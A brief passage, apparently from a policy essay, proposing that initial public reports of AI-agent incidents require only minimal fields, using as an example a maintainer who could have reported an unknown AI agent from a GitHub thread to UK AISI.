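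It would be unreasonable to expect a member of the public to complete ten fields for each of nine parts, so a first report should require very little, as in drug reporting. It would need only an identifiable run, an identifiable reporter, a description of the behavior, and at least one part with a code other than 2. The maintainer in this case could have supplied all of that from the GitHub thread, listing "unknown AI agent" as the suspect, and UK AISI could have filled in the rest later.
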